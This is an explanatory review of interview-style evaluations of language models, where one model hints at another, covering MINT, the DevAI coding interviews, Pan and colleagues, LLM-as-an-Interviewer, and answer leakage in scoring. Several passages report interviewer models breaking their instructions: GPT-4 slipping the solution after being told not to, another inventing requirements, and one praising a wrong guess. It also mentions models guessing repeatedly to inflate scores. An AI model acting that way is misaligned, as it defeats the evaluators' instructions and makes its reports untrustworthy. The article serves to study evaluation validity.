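# Language models that interview other language models: hints, leaked answers and comparison with human testers

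## How one language model interviews another

In most tests of language models, the model gives one answer to each question and a program marks it. An interview-style evaluation adds a second model, which reads the answer, sends back a message about it and lets the first model try again. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, call the model that gives guidance the interviewer and the model under test the interviewee. Other researchers use "teacher" and "student", or "user" and "code model", for similar roles. The interviewer often has the correct solution in its prompt, which lets it give precise help but also makes the scores hard to interpret, because such help can look the same as a disguised answer.

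### The loop and the messages in it

The evaluators begin with a task and a reference solution, which is a worked solution or final answer that they treat as correct. The interviewee makes a first attempt, and a checker determines whether it passes. The checker may be a program that compares answers, a suite of software tests, or another language model. If the attempt fails, the interviewer reads the attempt and writes a message, and the interviewee reads the message and tries again. This repeats until an attempt passes or the interviewee reaches the limit on attempts.

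Studies differ in how many rounds they allow and how much of the conversation the interviewee sees. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, allow up to ten attempts and vary how many past turns the interviewee can see. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, allow five rounds of feedback on coding problems and show the interviewee only its latest attempt and the latest message.

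What the interviewer sends matters more than how often. A bare verdict ("wrong") carries one bit of information. A hint should help the interviewee improve its answer without stating the solution. A correction replaces a faulty part with the right one, as when a reviewer rewrites a line of code. A follow-up question asks for something further, such as the reason for a step or the answer to a changed version of the problem, and its main use is to gather more evidence about what the interviewee can do. (In practice the borders blur. "Are you sure about the sign?" is a question in form and a hint in effect.)

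Some of the interviewer's messages only supply information missing from the task. Pan and colleagues cut each coding problem down to a one-sentence summary before showing it to the interviewee. One problem was to calculate how long an airline passenger waits for lunch, and the summary omitted the order in which the attendants serve the seats. A message pointing out that order restores part of the question, so needing it does not show a weakness in the interviewee.

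A leak is content in a hint that lets the interviewee reach the correct answer without doing the work the task is meant to test. Whether a hint leaks therefore depends on what the evaluators wanted to test.

The equation $x^3 - 3x - 5 = 0$ has three roots, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the task is to find their product. Nobody has to solve the equation. The left side equals $(x-a)(x-b)(x-c)$, and multiplying that out gives a constant term of $-abc$. The constant term in the equation is $-5$, so $abc = 5$. Suppose the interviewee answers $-5$. The interviewer could reply in any of these ways, from least help to most:

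1. "Wrong." The interviewee must find the error by itself, or start over.
2. "Look again at how the constant term relates to the roots." The interviewee now knows where to look, but still has to recall or derive the relation and apply it.
3. "Write the cubic as $(x-a)(x-b)(x-c)$ and multiply it out." The method is there. The algebra remains, and so does the comparison with the original equation.
4. "The constant term of that product is $-abc$, and in your equation it is $-5$." One change of sign remains.
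5. "The product is 5." The interviewee only has to copy.

If the task tests knowledge of how roots relate to coefficients, the third reply already gives most of it away. If it tests careful algebra, the third reply is harmless and the fourth is the leak. Even the bare verdict can reveal the answer here, since a model told that $-5$ is wrong may simply try 5. The hint "check the sign" would give the answer away completely, even though it is only three words long and doesn't state the answer.

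### What the interviewer knows

Privileged information is anything about the solution that the interviewer can see and the interviewee cannot. Evaluators choose how much of it to provide, from the full worked solution to none. MINT, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), provided none by default and used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of a human to give feedback. A simulated user, a model that plays a customer, a patient or a developer, is somewhat different because it usually knows what that person wants but not how to get it.

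| The interviewer holds | What it can do with this | What can go wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full solution | Compare the attempt with a correct one, step by step | It passes on steps of the solution | Rontogiannis and colleagues; Pan and colleagues |
| Only the final answer | Tell right from wrong, then work out the error itself | It gives away the answer, or misjudges the reasoning | One condition in Cupiał and colleagues |
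| Only a user's goal | Answer questions about what the user wants | It behaves unlike a real user | Simulated customers, patients and developers |
| Nothing extra | Comment as well as its own ability allows | It approves wrong answers, or solves the task and leaks its own solution | Default in MINT; baseline in Cupiał and colleagues |

The labels in the literature do not always match these distinctions. Pan and colleagues call their interviewer a simulated user, although it has both the complete question and a correct solution, which few real users do. They gave it the solution to narrow the gap between a language model and an expert programmer, and instructed it not to reveal the solution. Cupiał and colleagues instead made "nothing extra" their baseline, because smaller models tend to reveal the solution when they have it.

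### Why evaluators use interviews, and what the scores mean

One reason to interview a model is to give it partial credit. A program that fails to load its data will also fail every later step, so a single-attempt test can't show whether the model could have done the rest. Rontogiannis and colleagues use hints to get the interviewee past an early error so that they can assess the later steps. The exchange also shows which mistakes a model fixes when the interviewer points them out and which it repeats.

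Interviews are also more realistic than single questions. Wang and colleagues found that roughly 73% of about 94,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users had more than one turn. A model's rank on single answers may not predict its rank in conversation well. When Pan and colleagues compared ten models on three coding benchmarks, the order often changed between the two settings.

Human-in-the-loop testing, in which real people question, guide or use the model, is the obvious way to make a test realistic, but it costs much more than using another model. The people who wrote feedback for Wang and colleagues took an average of 96 seconds per message, or about $90 per hundred messages at the average US private-sector wage of 2023. Running one model through all of MINT with GPT-4 giving the feedback cost around $100, which the researchers estimated was roughly 7% of the price with human annotators.

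An interview yields an unassisted score, from the first attempt alone, and an assisted score, from the state of things after hints, feedback or further attempts. Cupiał and colleagues write these as acc@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, and acc@K, the share solved within $K$ attempts. The raw gain is the difference between them. The normalized gain divides that difference by the room that was left:

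$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{acc@}K - \text{acc@}1}{1 - \text{acc@}1}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has a raw gain of 30 points, while one that goes from 80% to 90% has a raw gain of only 10 points. Both have a normalized gain of one half, because each solved half of the tasks it had first failed.

Unlike an unassisted score, which describes one model under one set of test conditions, an assisted score also depends on the interviewer, the number of attempts and what the two models told each other. It is therefore not simply a better estimate of what the interviewed model can do. In MINT, the success rate of GPT-3.5 rose by 15.2 points with feedback from GPT-4 but fell by 10.4 points with feedback from a long-context version of GPT-3.5.

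An interviewee may also improve for reasons other than the feedback. Cupiał and colleagues note that it may draw a fresh sample, fix the format of its answer, or benefit from more computation. To separate these effects from that of the messages, researchers need a retry baseline, a control in which the interviewee gets the same number of attempts but no informative feedback. Without one, an improvement after five rounds of hints doesn't show that the hints helped.

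### Dynamic assessment

Psychologists were scoring people on how they respond to help long before anyone could test a language model this way. The idea goes back to Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934. He described a "zone of proximal development", the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve with guidance. Dynamic assessment builds that guidance into the test. Ordinary intelligence tests forbid it because the psychologists who give them typically regard help with the problems as a source of measurement error (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, 2018, *Dynamic assessment*).

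One influential version comes from Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, and related work by the same group. After each wrong response, learners received a more explicit hint from a list written in advance, and their score was the amount of help they needed. Feng and Heffernan (2010), in *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System*, reported that this dynamic score correlated at 0.60 with learners' gains from pre-test to post-test, compared with 0.45 for a conventional ability score.

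*Differences in Need for Instruction* (Bosma, Stevenson and Resing, 2017) describes a ladder of prompts of this kind, used with Dutch second-graders who had low arithmetic scores. The children had to fit rods into holes of different depths so that the tops lined up. If a child chose a rod at random, the tester first reminded the child to look again carefully. Later prompts told the child to think about the depth of the hole, then to mark the height of the previous rod on a measuring stick. Finally, the tester showed the exact length needed. The tester gave only as many prompts as the child needed and used the number of prompts as the measurement.

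Feng and Heffernan applied the method to a computer tutor and faced the same problem that retry baselines address in language models. Their earlier work had found that counts of hints and attempts helped predict pupils' state mathematics scores, but the assisted condition had also taken more time, which could have explained the better predictions. So they compared 40 minutes of ordinary test items with 40 minutes of items plus help, using logs from 1,392 pupils over two school years. The items with help explained more of the variation in state scores, 24.0% against 17.4% in the first year and 42.6% against 37.7% in the second, even though pupils completed at most half as many items. The advantage was modest, and only marginally significant in a cross-validation on the first year's data (p = 0.10).

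How much prompts raise scores also depends on the test. In *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence*, prompts raised the mean score of 23 readers from 45 to 47 on an easier English test and from 30 to 41 on a harder one. Elliott and colleagues write that, three decades after Campione and Brown, support for the field as a whole still came mainly from case studies, and no systematic research had yet linked its assessments to better teaching.

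*The Influence of Computerized Dynamic Assessment on the Learning Potential* divides the methods into those that use prompts designed in advance and those in which the examiner adapts the help to the learner, and notes that adaptive help takes more time and labour. Language models greatly reduce that time and labour, but the amount of help becomes harder to compare. Needing three prompts from a fixed sequence means much the same for every child, while two interviewees that each needed three improvised hints may have had very different amounts of help. MINT and Cupiał and colleagues mainly report how many tasks the interviewee solved, which avoids this problem but leaves the amount of help unmeasured.

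### MINT

MINT appeared in September 2023. The models it tested are now of historical interest, but its design is still a good template. Wang and colleagues pooled 29,307 problems from eight existing datasets covering reasoning, programming and a text-based household simulation. They kept 586 after dropping problems that GPT-3.5 finished too quickly. The interviewee had five turns. In each, it could run Python code or propose an answer, with a limit of two proposed answers in total.

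Each of twenty models did this with two kinds of user. If the model's first proposal was wrong, the "lazy user" told it only that. With the informative user, GPT-4 also commented on every turn. Both versions allowed the same number of turns and proposals, so the lazy user was close to a retry baseline, and the difference between the versions estimates what GPT-4's comments added. This difference was about 2 to 17 percentage points, but GPT-4's own score fell from 69.5% to 68.8% when it received its own feedback.

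The researchers also put the reference solution in GPT-4's prompt when it interviewed GPT-3.5. The gain from feedback nearly doubled on programming, from 9.6 to 18.4 points, and rose from 13.4 to 16.9 on reasoning. On the household tasks, a gain of 24.6 points became a loss of 9.0, perhaps because reasonable routes that differed from the reference confused GPT-4. The larger programming gain could come from sharper diagnosis or more leakage, and success rates alone do not show which.

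To find out whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for a person, two annotators wrote feedback for 113 partly finished attempts, and two others compared it with GPT-4's. They judged GPT-4's feedback more helpful in 54.9% of cases, equally helpful in 36.3% and less helpful in 8.8%. After one feedback message, GPT-3.5 succeeded 32.7% of the time if a person had written it and 33.6% if GPT-4 had. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of feedback were about equally useful, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 leaked answers. "Helpful" meant helpful for getting the task right, so a message that gave the answer would count as the most helpful.

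A transcript published by Wang and colleagues shows how this can happen. The task was to find the product of the roots of $x^3 - 3x - 5 = 0$. GPT-3.5 used a correct formula but entered the constant term as 5 instead of $-5$, and got $-5$. GPT-4 approved the work and told it to submit. After the checker rejected the answer, GPT-4 wrongly identified the formula as the error. As a replacement, it gave the same formula in different notation, with the correct numbers filled in: $(-1)^3 \cdot \frac{-5}{1}$. GPT-3.5 evaluated the expression, submitted 5 and passed. GPT-4's instructions had told it to act like a teacher and not to give away the solution, but its hint left only arithmetic. The task still counts as a success with feedback.

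Wang and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, which is that their metrics measure only outcomes. They wrote that models should be penalized for guessing repeatedly to raise their scores, but MINT does not do this. They removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, but a model that guesses blindly among four options and avoids its first choice the second time will still be right half the time with two proposals, compared with a quarter of the time with one.

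## A coding interview in which the interviewer holds the solution

MINT marks each task as passed or failed. That works for an equation, but a longer program can fail at one step and be correct at all the others. Rontogiannis and colleagues score each step separately in their interview, which they released in August 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They also published their prompts and a sample of the hints, so readers can check how much of the solution the interviewer revealed.

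### The tasks and the graph of requirements

The tasks come from DevAI, a benchmark from 2024 with 55 programming assignments in machine learning and data science. Each assignment has its own list of requirements. One assignment is to build a program that detects the sentiment of tweets, using a public collection called Sentiment140, and it has five requirements:

- R0: load Sentiment140.
- R1: clean the text by removing punctuation, special characters and stop words (very common words such as "the").
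- R2: turn the words into vectors with Word2Vec or GloVe, two standard ways of representing words as numbers.
- R3: train a support vector machine, a type of classifier.
- R4: write the classifier's accuracy to a file.

R1 depends on R0 because data must be loaded before it can be cleaned. DevAI lists the dependencies of every requirement, and together they form a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from earlier steps to later ones and never loop back.

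Suppose a task has a set $R$ of $m$ requirements. Let $g(r)$ be 1 if the checker accepts requirement $r$ in the first attempt and 0 if not, and let $P(r)$ be the requirements that $r$ depends on, its parents. The score before hints (Equation 1 in the paper, here in slightly different notation) is

$$S_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r \in R} g(r)\prod_{p \in P(r)} g(p)$$

The product over the parents is 1 if all of them pass (or if there are none) and 0 otherwise, so a requirement earns credit only if it and all its parents pass. The score after hints, $S'_G$ (Equation 2), is the same formula applied to the interviewee's revised program.

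If an interviewee's code for the Sentiment140 task is sound except that the loader looks for the data in the wrong place, only R0 fails.

| Requirement | Listed parents | Code is sound | Earns credit, formula as written | Earns credit, recursive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, load | none | no | no | no |
| R1, clean | R0 | yes | no | no |
| R2, vectors | R0, R1 | yes | no | no |
| R3, classifier | R0, R1, R2 | yes | no | no |
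| R4, accuracy file | R1, R2, R3 | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula as written gives 0.2, because the list of parents for R4 leaves out R0. This is odd, since a program with no data has no accuracy to report. If a requirement counts only when its parents also count, the score is 0. This recursive reading is closer to the researchers' description of a dependency, but they do not say which version their software used.

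Then the interviewer sends a working loader, and the interviewee pastes it in. All five requirements pass, and the score is 1.0. This one hint has raised the score by 0.8 or 1.0, although the step it repaired would be worth only 0.2 if each requirement counted equally.

Most of that jump is legitimate, because the interviewee wrote the other four steps by itself and the broken loader had kept them from counting. But the interviewee also gets credit for R0, the loader, which it only copied. A scoring rule could give credit for the later steps once the loader works without counting the loader itself, which would make the score 0.8, but Equation 2 counts both. A rewrite that breaks an early step can likewise make the score collapse, even though the rest of the code is fine.

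### How the interview runs

The interviewee first submits a complete set of files, including a script that runs them in order. A sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, executes the program and records its output and any errors. The interviewer reads these together with the requirements, the submitted code and the reference solution, and writes a hint. The interviewee must then return the whole program again, not just the changed part. This repeats until the interviewer finds every requirement satisfied and replies "INTERVIEW IS OVER", or until the interview reaches a fixed number of rounds. (The researchers do not give the limit, but their examples include hints from a seventh trial.)

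The interviewer decides when to stop, but a separate judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scores the program. Software splits the program into chunks and finds the one closest in meaning to each requirement. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether that chunk satisfies the requirement and explains why.

In the protocol Rontogiannis and colleagues describe, the interviewee receives the hint but not the error messages. If a download fails because of a security certificate, for example, the interviewee receives that information only if the interviewer passes it on. Part of any improvement in scores may therefore come from information that a programmer would see on the screen after running the code, without an interviewer.

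The final score also describes the last version of the program, not the best one, so a program that is good on the first attempt can still score badly if it has become worse by the seventh. In contrast, the share of tasks solved within $K$ attempts, which Cupiał and colleagues use, can't fall as attempts are added. An interviewer that fails to stop in time makes a decline more likely. In one published example, the interviewee receives a review concluding that its heart-disease program meets every requirement, but without the agreed stopping phrase. If the software waited for that phrase, the interviewee would have had to rewrite a finished program.

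The researchers also told the interviewer to ask for code comments that link each part of the program to its requirement, and most of the published hints include this request. These comments could raise the score without improving the program, by helping the judge match code to requirements. The size of this effect is unknown, and the instructions for the first attempt also included the request.

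### Minimal hints and mandatory snippets

The interviewer worked from two sets of instructions that encourage different behavior. In the first, Rontogiannis and colleagues ask for the smallest hint that lets the interviewee find its mistake. Each hint should raise exactly one issue and not solve the task too early. Their example of a good hint is "Verify the dimensions of your array."

In the second, the interviewer is told to base its hints on the reference solution and to make them more explicit if the same error persists. If the interviewee still repeats the mistake, the interviewer should supply code snippets from the reference solution. For downloading the dataset, the instructions require the interviewer, in capital letters, to provide the reference code without giving hints first. In the Sentiment140 example, that code is R0.

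The published hints follow the second set more closely than the first. In task S26, the interviewee o3-mini had to build a recommender system from Amazon reviews of electronics. Its program read from a local file and fell back on dummy data. The interviewer told o3-mini to call the function `load_dataset` with the dataset name `McAuley-Lab/Amazon-Reviews-2023` and the configuration `raw_review_Electronics`. Those three strings essentially give o3-mini the one line of code it needs to load the data.

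In task S38, a spam filter for the Enron emails, o4-mini first tried to download the data from an address that failed. The interviewer recommended the library used in the reference solution. The next program crashed because it looked for a column called "Category". The interviewer replied that the column was called "Spam/Ham", and added that "spam" should become 1 and "ham" 0.

In one hint on the Sentiment140 task, the interviewer raised at least four issues, though its instructions allowed only one per hint. It told GPT-3.5 which loading call to use, where to get ready-made word vectors, how to renumber the sentiment labels, and that it should add comments. The renumbering isn't among requirements R0 to R4, but the interviewer described it as required. It had apparently turned a detail of the reference solution into a requirement, which its instructions also forbade.

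Only some of this counts as a leak. The interviewee could not open the file, so no amount of skill would have produced a column name, and a colleague would simply have supplied it. But in another S26 hint, the interviewer told o3-mini to drop its method of training the recommender and use the one in the reference solution, down to the function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The interviewer said the existing method might run too slowly, yet choosing a method that runs in reasonable time is surely part of what a machine-learning assignment tests.

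Some hints were closer to the stated ideal. A program by GPT-4.1-mini crashed because part of its neural network expected a larger image than it received. The interviewer told GPT-4.1-mini to check the dimensions after each layer, which is almost exactly the researchers' example. The interviewer then described the simpler network in the reference solution.

### Which models improved, and which got worse

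Five OpenAI models served as interviewees. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, Rontogiannis and colleagues report these average scores, as percentages of requirements passed:

| Interviewee | Before hints | After hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 | −28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 | −9.5 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 | +0.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 | +8.3 |

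Two models improved, one hardly changed and two got worse. The researchers report spreads of 14 to 25 points around the averages but do not say what the spreads measure. If they are standard deviations over the 55 tasks, and the two runs are treated as independent, the gains of GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini are each about twice their standard error. These gains are probably real, but the evidence is not strong.

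The researchers also ran the interviews with GPT-4o-mini as the interviewer. They show those results in a chart without printed values and describe most interviewees' gains as marginal. GPT-3.5 had the same difficulties as before. GPT-4.1-mini got worse again, which the researchers attribute partly to weak hints and partly to its poor use of repeated feedback.

GPT-3.5 is the extreme case. The researchers point to its short context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and to its failure to reproduce the whole program when asked. This is plausible, because when a model returns only the corrected file, the judge treats the rest of the program as deleted. If so, the result reflects difficulty with the interview format more than with programming.

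GPT-4.1-mini is clearly better than GPT-4o-mini on conventional tests. It solves 24% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, while GPT-4o-mini solves 9%. On a test of instruction following, it scores 84% to GPT-4o-mini's 78%. But after hints from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini led by more than 8 points. The researchers conclude that single-attempt test scores are a poor predictor of how much a model gains from feedback. Five models are too few to establish this in general, but they provide a counterexample to the assumption that these scores are a reliable predictor.

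When the researchers sorted the changes by type of requirement, every model improved most in "Dataset or Environment", which covers problems such as finding, downloading and loading the data. They suggest that the reference material in the hints was particularly effective there because many tasks use recent or obscure datasets that the models had rarely seen in training. This is also the only category in which the interviewer was instructed to hand over the code, so the interviewee had the least left to do. The other categories showed no common pattern across models.

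The spread of o4-mini's scores fell from 25 to 14 points as its average rose, as one would expect if hints mainly raised scores on tasks where the model had scored near zero because of a failed first step.

### How good were the solutions and the hints?

DevAI has no official solutions, so the researchers made their own and had the same judge evaluate them. The judge found that the solutions met 92.6% of the 365 requirements, and 41 of the 55 solutions passed completely. Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute the failures to datasets that are no longer public and to the judge sometimes rejecting correct work. They found that more capable judges also made such errors.

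This is good enough for the interviews to make sense, but it limits how precisely the scores can be interpreted. If most of the remaining 7.4% are errors by the judge, even a perfect interviewee would lose a few points. The failures also vary by field. All six financial tasks have a solution that passes completely, but only nine of fourteen computer vision tasks and five of nine generative modelling tasks do. The check is partly circular, because a mistake that the judge tends to overlook would pass in both a reference solution and an interviewee's program.

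Experts rated 100 of the hints, 20 for each interviewee, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.32 with GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer and 3.48 when the study was repeated with GPT-4o-mini.

In the appendix, Rontogiannis and colleagues write that most scores cluster near 3, that most hints were only moderately effective, and that this probably explains the small gains. They appear to be describing both interviewers, which seems to contradict the higher figure. If more than half of the ratings were 3 or lower, the average could not be above 4.0, even if all the others were 5. So the remark fits GPT-4o-mini, but it can't be right for GPT-4.1-mini unless "near 3" includes many 4s.

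The rating form is a bigger problem than this discrepancy. Experts give a single number for whether the hint helped with a specific obstacle, whether it was minimal and, if it wasn't, whether the interviewee would otherwise have stayed stuck. A hint containing the exact loading code can therefore get a 5 if the expert thinks nothing less would have worked. A high average is evidence that the experts found the hints useful and reasonable, but it doesn't show how often the interviewer gave away part of the solution. The form also included at least one message that only confirmed that a program met all the requirements, and it isn't clear what a rating of that would mean. The researchers do not report how many experts took part or how well they agreed.

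People rated hints in this study but, unlike in MINT, nobody wrote any for comparison, so the study cannot show whether a human interviewer with the same reference solution would have revealed less or helped more.

### Do single-attempt tests underestimate models?

Rontogiannis and colleagues say their results suggest that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" what language models can do. The best argument for this is the Sentiment140 example, in which a model that can clean text, build vectors and train a classifier gets almost no credit because it doesn't know where a file is. The score is a poor measure of its ability to do machine learning. In an ordinary workplace, somebody would tell it where the file is and wouldn't hold the question against it.

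However, the averages do not support the word "severely". After hints from GPT-4.1-mini, the five interviewees' scores fell by 4.4 points on average, though they rose by 1.7 if GPT-3.5 is left out. The best score was 58.9 with hints and 55.8 without. These results support the much weaker claim that some individual failures were clearly recoverable, and that o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini had enough of them to raise their average scores noticeably.

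The recovered failures may not reveal a problem with single-attempt testing. If a model failed because the assignment omitted the dataset's location, the location could be added to the assignment. The researchers could have given every model the download code at the start, allowed one attempt and scored the later requirements. If the scores had risen as much as they did with an interviewer, the fault would lie in the wording of the tasks, not in testing with one attempt. They didn't run this comparison or let an interviewee revise its program using only the raw error messages, and they report no retry baseline. Without these controls, the gains of 7 and 8 points could come from the loader, the error messages, the extra attempts or real guidance about programming.

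The limitations they list include the central difficulty, which is that overly specific hints may reveal solutions and vague ones may not produce any improvement.

### When part of the question is missing too

Pan and colleagues had published a related experiment with better controls six months earlier, in February 2025. Their interviewer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also has the solution, but it must supply the details missing from the one-sentence problem summaries. The full problem descriptions in APPS, one of the three benchmarks, average 1,561 characters, while the example summaries the researchers wrote to guide the shortening average 85.

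They compared four types of feedback, using one type throughout each interview:

- **Sentence:** one sentence about what is wrong, of at most 50 words.
- **Paragraph:** the same in up to 100 words.
- **Code feedback:** the faulty lines, each with its replacement.
- **Query rephrasing:** a new version of the short question, no longer than the old one, with more useful details in it.

These four types of feedback came from earlier research on programmers. The researchers then read 100 published conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found that almost all of the feedback fit one of these types. The interviewer had instructions not to copy the code when it wrote a sentence or a paragraph, but to copy it when it gave code feedback, which had to contain the corrected line.

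The experiment had two points of comparison. In one, the model got the full question and a single attempt. In the other, it got the short question and criticized its own work for five rounds, which roughly matches the computation used in the interviews. The scores are the average percentage of software tests that the programs passed, over ten models (nine on part of APPS):

| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
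|---|---|---|---|
| Full question, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Short question, self-criticism | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Short question, sentence | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Short question, paragraph | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Short question, code feedback | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Short question, query rephrasing | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

On APPS, code feedback from the interviewer produces a score more than twelve times that of self-criticism. Much of this difference comes from restoring information that the researchers had removed from the question, which the self-criticizing model never gets back. A better comparison is with the first row, where the interviewee has the whole question. Compared with one attempt at the full question, paragraph and code feedback both score higher on APPS, only code feedback does on ClassEval, and no form of feedback does on LiveCodeBench.

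An extra test in the published version more directly separates the benefit of seeing the full question from the benefit of the interviewer's help. Pan and colleagues gave five models the full LiveCodeBench questions and let them criticize their own work, with no interviewer. GPT-4o scored 76.7%, compared with 74.5% when it had the short question and paragraphs from an interviewer with the solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.1%, compared with 82.1%. Four of the five models did better with the full question and no interviewer, and only Cohere's Aya did better with the paragraphs. So for most of these models, knowing the full task helped more than having an interviewer who knew the answer. This is close to the comparison that the DevAI study lacks.

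Code feedback raises a different suspicion because it brought the models' scores closer together. In the per-model results of Pan and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst model was 61 points with one attempt at the full question and 27 points with code feedback. Gemma-7B, one of the weakest models, passed 34.7% of the LiveCodeBench tests with one attempt at the full question, 28.5% with paragraph feedback and 52.4% with code feedback. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest model on the full questions, dropped from 96.1% to 71.2% with code feedback.

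The most likely explanation is that the interviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a good part of the programs. If every interviewee pastes in its lines, their scores partly reflect its ability. This is an inference, because the researchers did not measure how much code the interviewees copied. But a leak would produce roughly this pattern, in which a weak model can use a replacement line but not an explanation.

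Even with the solution, the interviewer was sometimes wrong about whether a program worked. The researchers had GPT-4o check whether each message correctly treated the program as right or wrong. Paragraphs passed this check 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Code feedback passed 94% of the time on APPS but only 79% on LiveCodeBench and 77% on ClassEval. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the interviewee, it improved just as often after a sentence or paragraph with the wrong verdict as after one with the right verdict. The researchers note that a message with the wrong verdict may still contain a useful suggestion. Some of the improvement may also have had little to do with the message.

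Reka's score fell sharply here, as GPT-3.5's did in the DevAI interviews. Reka passed 67.0% of the ClassEval tests on the full questions, but only about 10% or 11% with sentence, paragraph or code feedback. With query rephrasing, which doesn't show the model its earlier program, it passed 60.0%. This suggests that Reka has trouble revising existing code, perhaps because of the format, though the researchers don't explain the drop.

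Some models moved four places in the ranking between the full-question test and an interview, but the top models mostly stayed near the top. The researchers measured the overall change on a scale where 0 means the same order, 0.73 is the average for two unrelated orders of ten models, and 1 means a complete reversal. The twelve comparisons ranged from 0.04 to 0.36, so the change was at most about half the average for unrelated orders.

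Some of the movement may also be noise. On LiveCodeBench with code feedback, Gemma-2-27B fell from fifth place to eighth, but it scored less than 3 points below the model in fifth place, and each of those scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The distances that Pan and colleagues report show several models in the middle and lower part of the table trading places, and the type of feedback affects which ones do. That is a milder change than the one in their conclusion, which says that relative performance changes "radically".

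## Interviews that rewrite test questions and ask follow-ups

In the coding interviews, the interviewer's messages mainly helped the interviewee past its mistakes. Other researchers use the conversation to find out whether a model understands the answer it has given. *Interview Evaluation* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2023) is an early version for conversational question answering, in which a user seeks information through a series of connected questions. The usual benchmarks replayed recorded conversations between two people and put the human's answers, not the model's, into the history before each new question, so a model never had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Li and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write each question during the conversation. They tested four models on the QuAC dataset and two on CoQA, and reported that the result was more natural and coherent. ChatGPT's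 questions also had to guide the model towards the correct answer, so the protocol mixed testing with helping.

### Rewriting, feedback and the missing numbers

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, which they revised in 2025, turned the interview into a general procedure. The interviewer, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, rewrites a benchmark question, gives feedback on wrong answers and asks a follow-up question. The procedure ends with a written report on the interviewee. The interviewer has privileged information at almost every step:

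| Step | What the interviewer sees | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a mathematics problem | The original question | The same question with a key value replaced by an unknown |
| Rewriting a factual question | The question and the reference solution | A new question that the same solution answers |
| Feedback | The question, the reference solution, the latest answer and earlier feedback | A verdict, then a hint |
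| Follow-up to a solved mathematics problem | The reference solution and the interviewee's own solution | A question about the interviewee's reasoning |
| Follow-up to a failed mathematics problem | The reference solution, the earlier exchange and the type of error | A question about the concept or the wording that caused trouble |
| Follow-up to a factual question | The reference facts, marked by whether the answer covered them | A question about a missing fact |
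| Report | Summaries of the individual interviews | An overview of strengths and weaknesses |

The questions came from four benchmarks. MATH is a set of mathematics problems and DepthQA a set of science and engineering questions that need long answers, and the researchers drew 500 questions from each. They also used 316 reasoning problems from MINT and the 80 two-turn conversations of MT-Bench. The six interviewees were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two small mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. All of them are now old. On the two reasoning sets, the percentages of correct answers were:

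| Interviewee | MATH, original question | MATH, rewritten, 1st attempt | MATH, rewritten, 3rd attempt | MINT, 1st attempt | MINT, 3rd attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 63.6 | 75.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 34.6 | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 12.8 | 30.0 | 53.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 14.0 | 8.8 | 34.8 | 15.5 | 50.9 |
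| Qwen2.5-Math | 45.4 | 30.3 | 48.3 | 21.5 | 34.2 |

Every model did worse on the rewritten MATH questions and improved after two rounds of feedback. The feedback also moved Llama 3.1 70B ahead of Qwen2.5-Math and dropped Llama 3.1 8B from fourth place to last. The models had less room to improve on DepthQA, which is scored by precision, the share of the interviewee's statements that are correct. By the third attempt, the six models scored between 90.7% and 99.9%.

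The rewriting makes the MATH results hard to interpret. In one example, a recipe for a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups of flour, and the question is how many cups two five-pound cakes need. The interviewer replaced 1.5 with $y$, which changes the answer from 7.5 to $5y$ and leaves the reasoning intact. But Kim and colleagues also instructed the interviewer to remove data without which the problem cannot be solved, and their published transcript shows what this can lead to. The original problem states that

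$$\sqrt{104\sqrt{6}+468\sqrt{10}+144\sqrt{15}+2006} = a\sqrt{2}+b\sqrt{3}+c\sqrt{5}$$

for positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and asks for $abc$. The rewritten version has $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ in place of the four numbers. A symbolic answer still exists, $\sqrt{xyz/8}$, but Llama 3.1 70B guessed that $a$, $b$ and $c$ were all 1. The next message in the transcript congratulates it on a correct answer. Llama then replies that the exact values of 104, 468, 144 and 2006 had helped.

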